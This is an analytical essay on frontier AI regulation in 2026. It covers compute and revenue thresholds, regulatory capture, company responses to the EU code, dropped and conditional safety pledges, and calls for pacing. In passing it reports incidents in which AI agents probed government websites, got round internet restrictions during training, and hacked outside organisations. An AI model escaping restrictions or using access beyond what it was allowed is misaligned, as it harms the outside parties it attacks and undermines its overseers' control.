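In the original study, people's rates of Unsafe play had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 90 followers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of grievance, and about 360 in each group for a 5-point effect.

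Using language models instead of people would be cheaper but probably misleading, because a model might just act out the role it is given, such as that of a player cheated by its rival. When Pham and colleagues changed a model's assigned attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, its Unsafe play rose by 50.5 to 98.3 points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015).

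Researchers could also add a safety agreement by offering each follower a small payment before the race for promising to play Safe for five rounds. They would take the payment back if a random check showed that the follower had broken the promise. They could then see whether followers with a grievance turned down the offer, broke the promise, or kept it and played Unsafe after it expired.

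## Whether licences and compute thresholds shut out new entrants

An AI developer that helps write the rules for its industry can use them to put trailing competitors at a disadvantage. Critics of AI licensing think the leading developers are doing this in the name of safety, by asking for tests and permits that they can easily afford and a new entrant can't. Economists have taken this kind of suspicion seriously for decades. How well it fits AI depends on details such as which companies a rule covers and who pays for the tests.

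### How a licence can favour the leaders

The most obvious way licences could shut out new entrants is by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose every developer, whatever its size, had to spend $10 million a year (an invented figure) on testing, paperwork and lawyers. That would be 20 per cent of a $50 million budget but 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion one. The smaller company might have to give up a fifth of its engineers and chips to comply.

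Delay can do similar damage. A startup with costs of $50 million a year spends about $8 million during a two-month wait for approval, and it may have nothing else to sell, while a leader can keep selling its existing models. Delay is a large part of the case against testing before release made by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August predicting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. He added that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. Amodei himself says a drug typically takes seven to eight years, though much of that time goes on clinical trials, which have no close equivalent in AI.

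Delay hurts entrants only if they have to wait too. If a rule covers only the most capable models, the leaders wait while developers below the threshold keep working, much like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile.

Leading developers may also influence the rules. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. In his account, politicians supply it and industries give votes and money in return. He argued that an industry with enough political power will use the state to keep out new competitors. He also thought that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people who each lose a little.

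Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. The firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leader's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3. The leader then earns $2 more on every unit it still sells, even if no rival leaves the market.

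A fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it helps the leader mainly by making a rival leave or stay out. In the invented case, a startup that expects to make $15 million a year before compliance would pay the $10 million and carry on, while one that expects $8 million would give up. A leader with $5 billion in revenue would come out ahead if the startup's absence were worth more to it than the $10 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue, that it would also have to pay.

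None of this shows that a rule is unnecessary. A safety test could prevent a disaster and also protect the leaders' profits, and a leader could support it for both reasons.

### From Altman's licence to Amodei's principles

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Congress did not create one. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The state then enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices but not to ask for permission.

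In June 2026 Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI published its own framework the same month. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's framework would write several state laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator.

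Demis Hassabis followed in July with a plan for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted that by August the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Sacks said the body Hassabis proposed would be a government agency in disguise.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than his June proposal. It sets out five principles for legislation:

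- developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release;
- government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models, and the government could block both release and internal training;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's;
- developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
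- regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile but summarises the second principle in detail, mentions the licensed testers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the length of the wait.

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for an official to approve it, so a slow agency can hold it up indefinitely. If officials only have the power to block, the developer may go ahead unless they use it. Amodei's second principle falls between these arrangements, because the tests are mandatory but the government has to act to stop a model. An entrant's costs would depend heavily on what happened if no tester was available.

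At the start of December 2026 most of this was still only a proposal:

| Measure | Status | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law | Developers disclose safety practices and report serious incidents |
| Federal review order of 2 June | Signed, but voluntary | Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July | Outside evaluation, with government power to halt deployment |
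| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared with some congressional offices | Outside evaluation, with power for a court to halt a model |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Testing of frontier models across the industry |
| Amodei's five principles | Essay | Mandatory testing, with government power to halt training or release |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* confirms that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. But the government already has some power to stop a model. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export-control restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A frontier company can therefore lose access to its customers even without a licensing law.

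### The line at 10²⁵

Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported on it. Sacks attacked it the next day over its compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which is roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

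Sacks was right to call the bill "Anthropic-written". Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's June proposals into legislative language. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi).

The hundredfold gap amounts to only a few years of growth in training compute. If the leaders use five times as much each year, they cover it in about 2.9 years (log 100/log 5). At fourfold growth it takes 3.3 years, and at tenfold growth two. But a startup's own compute matters more. A startup that had trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and also increased its training compute fivefold a year would reach the threshold in about 17 months.

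A company with $50 million could plausibly afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40 per cent of that and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, with staff and failed experiments as further expenses. The hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million would then be about 70 per cent of the cost of the training run. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the run would cost $1.4 billion at the same prices, and the compliance cost would be trivial by comparison.

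Sacks therefore has a strong case against a rule that relies on a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold alone. But the June framework (Anthropic 2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models above that threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $50 million startup would be exempt however much compute it used. In the invented case, a company that met the revenue test would pay at most 2 per cent of its revenue, and one that met the spending test would pay at most 1 per cent of its research budget.

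It is less clear whether the October draft keeps this second condition. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Alex Bores, a New York politician, as saying that the draft closely matches the framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework but doesn't say whether the bill has them. Sacks is right that the draft would reach small companies if it dropped these tests, but if it kept them, it would reach startups only once they were no longer small.

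His word "eventually" allows that second reading. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry. A startup with $50 million in annual revenue that doubled every year would therefore pass it in a little over three years, and by then it could probably afford the lawyers.

### Two opposite complaints about one bill

Safety advocates disliked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm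 of not blocking the model. The draft also treated a model as dangerous only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft a "pretty reasonable" safety bill, but predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would be bad for safety but would help a startup that had to buy an audit. Sacks's fear of an expensive barrier and Bullock's fear of cheap audits can't both fully come true. Strict licensing for evaluators would address Bullock's concern, but it would leave fewer of them, so a new entrant might pay more and wait longer for an audit.

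Some critics thought Anthropic's real aim was to protect itself from the government. After the June suspension, it had an obvious reason to want a court to check the executive branch. Stigler's theory covers this motive too, since an industry can benefit from weak regulation as well as from regulation that keeps others out. But a court that protected Anthropic would also protect its smaller rivals, so entrants would have little reason to object.

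Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino answered criticisms about overriding state law, blocking models, the definition of danger, and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but none about the compute threshold.

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, before the bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei replied, in the argument over the "DMV" remark, that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down.

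A venture capitalist gains when it is cheap to start an AI company, and a leading AI company may gain when it is expensive, so it makes sense to check both sides' claims against the text of a rule. The text of the June framework favours small companies more than Sacks's criticism suggests.

### Making the rules easier on entrants

Legislators could raise the compute threshold. SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure in Anthropic's framework. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it accepted that number as a starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. A simple count of training compute may also miss much of the capability a model gains after its main training run or by learning from a larger model's outputs.

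Another idea is to raise the threshold as the leading developers use more compute, so that it always covers only the frontier. This works if danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, but if it depends on what a model can do, a rising threshold soon exempts dangerous models. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. A model as capable as today's leading ones, which now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, would fall below the threshold after about 20 months, compared with just over four years if the threshold were fixed. The framework proposes a yearly review and perhaps a later threshold based on capability. A capability threshold would avoid this problem but requires tests that regulators can trust.

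Revenue tests protect entrants more directly, and state laws use them as well. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both define large developers using a $500 million revenue threshold. But revenue measures how much a company can afford and is a poor guide to what its models can do. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget could train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the framework's compute threshold, and have no obligations under the framework. This is a serious gap if a catastrophe can start at any lab, as Gan assumes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would matter only if the developer got ahead of the safety line.

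Governments could pay for the tests instead of exempting anyone from them. Anthropic's framework suggests government funding or a common industry fund, mainly to keep evaluators independent of the companies they examine. An industry fund could also help entrants. Suppose two developers with revenues of $5 billion and $50 million each need $10 million of testing. If they share the $20 million in proportion to revenue, the smaller one pays about $200,000. The fund wouldn't pay for that developer's compliance staff or compensate it for time spent waiting.

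An entrant might also distrust the testers. Hot Air alleges that Anthropic's associates and allies would control many of the institutions that regulation relied on. The article is openly partisan, but even if the allegation were exaggerated, the worry would be reasonable, because testers see unreleased models and confidential reports. The framework would have evaluators disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and it suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random. Bullock complained that the October draft left out licensing, a stronger safeguard that the framework had suggested exploring.

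In extreme cases, the framework would let an agency require a company to restrict the use of a model it had already released. An open-weight developer can't do this, however much money it has. A regulator could exempt open-weight developers from that duty, but this would leave the public exposed if a model turned out to be dangerous. It could instead test their models more strictly before release, which would be safer but would harm small open-weight developers most, since a failed test might end their only product.

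### What entrants and their investors have done

Investors were fighting compute thresholds well before Anthropic's draft. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview the venture capital firm a16z published during its campaign against the California bill, Midha said that founders and investors felt blindsided and warned that other states would follow California. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by October 2025 Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The complaint about thresholds came before this spending and could explain some of it, though the donors presumably cared about other AI policies too.

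Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. Meta earns far more than $500 million, so it would be subject to the rules under every proposed revenue test. It can hardly object that the rules favour big companies over it, but it may object to the rules themselves or to competitors having shaped them. The withdrawal is hard to interpret without knowing Meta's reasons.

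Executives have also lobbied the White House directly. TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* says that on 28 May 2026 the administration pulled an order on reviewing AI models hours before the signing, after calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The version signed five days later made the review voluntary and cut it from 90 days to 30. TensorFeed is a weak source for private conversations, so the calls need better confirmation. If the account is right, two developers trying to catch up with the leaders helped win a much shorter review by objecting before the order was signed.

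It makes sense that investors and very large companies would lead these efforts. Suppose a rule would cost 100 startups $10 million each, and a $15 million campaign has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it. The campaign is worth $100 million to the startups together but only $1 million to each, so none would pay for it alone. An investor that owned a fifth of each startup would expect to gain $20 million, so it might well pay. Small companies with a real grievance may therefore barely appear in the lobbying record, even when wealthy investors with a slight one do.

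Anthropic has been spending too. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Amodei had promised in June that it would put substantial money behind its legislative proposals. Political spending alone is a poor sign of dissatisfaction, because a company that likes its position may spend just as heavily to protect it.

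There is no federal licence for AI developers, and companies can still hope to change the terms of any future law. This may become harder in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill to address the public's worries about AI, although the White House might resist it.

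## How developers that object to safety rules have acted

The EU's code of practice gave developers a choice to act on, whereas they can only argue about a licensing law that Congress hasn't passed. From July 2025, they could all sign the same text in full, in part or not at all. Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused.

### Three answers to the EU code

Each of these companies had a complaint about European rules. Mistral complained before the Commission published the code, in the letter asking for a delay to the AI Act. xAI gave its reasons when it announced its decision, saying that it supported the safety chapter but that other parts would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. Meta also issued a statement with its refusal, but Kroet notes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the company had previously accused the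 Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose models. Meta's grievance therefore came before its refusal and may explain it.

Mistral was one of the European companies that wanted more time to comply with the EU's AI rules, and Joel Kaplan of Meta said that Meta shared their concerns. Mistral still signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. This is probably because signing makes compliance easier to prove, which matters more to a small company than to one with Meta's legal staff, and because only Meta could hope for support from Washington.

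How much the three depend on the European market is hard to compare, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Mistral has its headquarters in France and presumably depends on Europe the most, which fits its decision to sign. But refusing the code doesn't mean leaving Europe. A company that breaks the Act's transparency rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This gives a company with little European business some reason to leave. The maximum fine would equal 30 per cent of a year's European sales for a company that earned a tenth of its revenue in Europe, compared with 5 per cent for one that earned 60 per cent there.

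Signing the code may also be worth less than it seemed in 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office didn't publicly name the recipients of its safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta got extra attention for refusing to sign. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This suggests that signing offers little protection when something goes wrong, although a regulator should ask questions after an incident.

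Meta can still sign, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline. The Commission keeps updating its list of signatories, and one version has 28 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter, but not Meta.

xAI has had other trouble in Europe. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over xAI's chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. That is evidence of weak safeguards at a company that signed only part of the code. It doesn't show that xAI would have done better if it had also signed the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the investigation falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

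### Whether Meta's safety practice got worse

A company can refuse a code and still do much of what it requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies that developers have published. In December 2025, five months after Meta's refusal, METR checked these policies for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights against theft, and conditions for halting development.

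| Developer | EU code | Elements in its policy | What the policy lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | 9 | Nothing |
| Meta | Refused | 9 | Nothing |
| Amazon | Signed | 8 | Halting development |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 6 | Halting development, testing for full capabilities, timing of tests |
| Cohere | Signed | 4 | Thresholds, halting development or deployment, testing for full capabilities, timing of tests |
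| Mistral | Signed | No published policy | |

Meta's policy had every element on METR's list, while Mistral, which signed the whole code, had published no policy. The code requires signatories to define levels of risk for their models, so Mistral may have written something for the AI Office that isn't public.

The count doesn't measure how good each policy is. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. xAI's does cover loss of control, but it describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits the company to little. A developer may also ignore its own policy.

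There is less evidence about what Meta did. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to do the same, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Outsiders have only Meta's word for why the model was late. Meta had also disclosed in August that Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta said that a mistake in the test's setup had let the model reach the internet. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had all signed the code, also reported that their own models had hacked outside organisations.

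So far, Meta has not signed, but there is no good evidence that its safety practice has worsened. A gradual decline could have gone unnoticed because nobody measured Meta's testing the same way before and after July 2025.

### Promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original signatories were supposed to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after that summit, METR counted 12 published policies, which leaves eight companies that hadn't published one.

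Meta and xAI were among the 12 companies that had published, and Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the eight that hadn't. All four had a complaint or were subject to restrictions they could resent. IBM hadn't published either, though it is a large company that signed the EU code in full. Having a grievance therefore doesn't seem to predict which companies kept this promise.

Distance from the frontier may better predict whether a developer has published a safety policy. Most of the developers with the strongest models had published one, and a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model may see little point in writing rules for it. But Cohere and Magic, which are much smaller than the leaders, did publish policies, so a lack of staff or money hardly excuses the developers that didn't.

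Publishing a policy is also far easier than accepting a limit on training, so a company that kept this promise might still break a more demanding one.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival doesn't match them. In April 2025, OpenAI put a clause in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase.

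The argument for such a clause is that once a competitor offers the same dangerous capability without a safeguard, keeping the safeguard achieves less but costs just as much. The clause may also discourage competitors from dropping safeguards. In the cartel conditions, it lowers P, the payoff after an agreement breaks down, because a developer that cheats soon faces competitors that have also cut their costs.

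Clauses that let a developer drop a safeguard when a rival does are risky, because one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year for its own reasons. If their promises are independent, an average of 4.5 developers keep the safeguard. If each has such a clause and uses it as soon as any rival stops, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that all five keep the safeguard, and otherwise none does, so the average falls to about three. The clauses would do as well as independent promises only if the threat of retaliation cut each developer's chance of dropping the safeguard first to about 2 per cent. OpenAI's clause is less automatic because it has conditions, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

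Meta's policy may depend indirectly on its rivals. It sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor already sells a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack.

A developer can also make its restraint conditional. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, describes a slowdown pledge from Anthropic that applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", reasoning that one rival would always refuse.

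### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

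Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and it is close to the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's new policy therefore no longer requires it to pause when a rival is just behind, which is when the leader takes the biggest risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

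The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The rewrite also fits Karpf's expectation that a leading company would revise its commitments when they became inconvenient, though he published this months afterwards. thezvi makes a related complaint that Anthropic wrote a safety framework separate from its main policy to satisfy California's SB 53. He thinks this shows that a developer can submit one document for the law and use another in practice.

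Anthropic had made the pledge on its own and changed it openly, so the rewrite wasn't defection in the ordinary sense. However, signatories of the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. It is debatable whether a policy that depends on the size of the company's lead still meets that promise.

Anthropic was one of the leading developers at the time. A theory in which excluded companies weaken their commitments and satisfied ones keep them would have predicted that Anthropic would keep its commitments, not weaken them. Meta, by comparison, refused the EU code but left its own published policy in place.

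### The call for pacing

Less than seven months after the rewrite, on the morning of 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first pacing essay, which asked the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hassabis added that "the details need working through". The endorsements committed them to very little, because none of them had agreed to a particular speed or date.

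David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a reasonable test, since a company that wanted rules only to hold back its competitors would have no reason to slow down first.

Zuckerberg objected to slower development before Amodei's essay appeared. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes an early August article in which he wrote that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. In September he argued that each lab already had good reasons to go at a safe pace, because customers wouldn't want agents that ignored their instructions and companies would be liable for any harm.

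It is a little odd for him to treat a one-month delay as so dangerous while presenting a delay of several months to Muse as clearly the right decision. He could reply that Meta's delay affected one company, while a policy would affect all of them. He may also mind being told to slow down more than the delay itself.

As an alternative, Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said the company would use most of its compute to serve customers instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that Wang called that race one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models. But the promise doesn't limit Meta's total compute. Meta planned to spend $145 billion in capital on compute in 2026, about twice as much as the year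 before. If its total compute doubled and research kept the same share, its research compute would double too.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected a slowdown. He told CBS News that he wanted the US to develop AI "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), though he didn't think speed should mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Unlike an excluded newcomer, Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers in the race and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down.

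### The accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

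According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord also sets no limit on speed or capability. Under its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had argued almost exactly this two weeks earlier, and he called the accord a significant positive step.

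Meta therefore refused the EU code but not every safety agreement. The code helps a regulator enforce a law that carries large fines, whereas a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. In the joining condition, the accord barely lowers a developer's payoff inside the agreement, and the president's goodwill may well raise it. Almost any developer would sign on those terms, with or without a grievance, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of who would accept a real limit.

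### Who slowed down and who didn't

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in September, and linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

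On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese developer.

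The real cost is probably lower, since smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

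Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same post provides some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic therefore seems to have at least partly met Sacks's challenge by accepting a delay before any law bound its rivals.

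Anthropic and then OpenAI also pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi credits both with letting evaluators in but says they haven't provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI systems may surpass people. Developers could raise the limit as safety methods improve. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want the whole industry to agree on common safety rules so that a cautious company doesn't lose to a reckless one. They didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

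Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October, and Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that they had reached the frontier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop.

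These releases are weak evidence that the companies ignored their own call for pacing. A developer may finish the main training of a model months before releasing it, so a model that came out in October could reflect decisions made that spring. The dates and sizes of new training runs would be better evidence, but developers rarely publish them.

Meta's dissent matters more now that the company claims to be at the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true only once the dissenting developer has caught up to the frontier.

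### Why the leaders slowed down

Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down because doing so carried little risk for them. Both had strong models and plenty of customers, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help them stay ahead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market flotation 11 days before it announced the delay. Meta was still trying to catch up in September, and it objected.

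This explanation doesn't fit the other companies well. xAI was also trying to catch up, but Musk endorsed pacing. Nvidia was doing extremely well and opposed it. Zuckerberg repeated his objection in the same interview in which he said that Meta had reached the frontier, although a few days at the frontier may be too short a time for a company to change its position. Anthropic was a leader but also had reasons to be dissatisfied. It had a dispute with the US military, and in June the government had cut off access to two of its models.

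Incidents explain OpenAI's behaviour better, because it stopped work after its own agents had got past restrictions. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. He has an obvious reason to prefer that account, and Anthropic had reported in July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Even if no single event caused the delay, a summer of such reports could have persuaded Anthropic that its old standard was too low. The incidents may also explain why Anthropic, which in February dropped its pledge to pause, was delaying its own training by November.

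The incidents can't explain why companies responded differently, because companies with similar incidents did so. Models from Meta and Google had also hacked outside companies. Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. Google's Hassabis endorsed one, but the company kept releasing models.

Politics probably mattered as well. Berkowitz notes that Amodei's first essay came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI could win votes, and that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This pressure applied to every large developer, so, like the incidents, it explains the timing of the autumn's promises better than the differences between companies. Those differences seem to fit each company's business interests more closely, since Anthropic would want rules that bind its rivals and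 Nvidia would oppose anything that reduces demand for chips.

Better evidence may come in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if security and alignment aren't good enough by then. If Anthropic does so while a rival overtakes it, a comfortable lead would no longer plausibly explain the delay.

| Company | Stated grievance | Response | Evidence of changed safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
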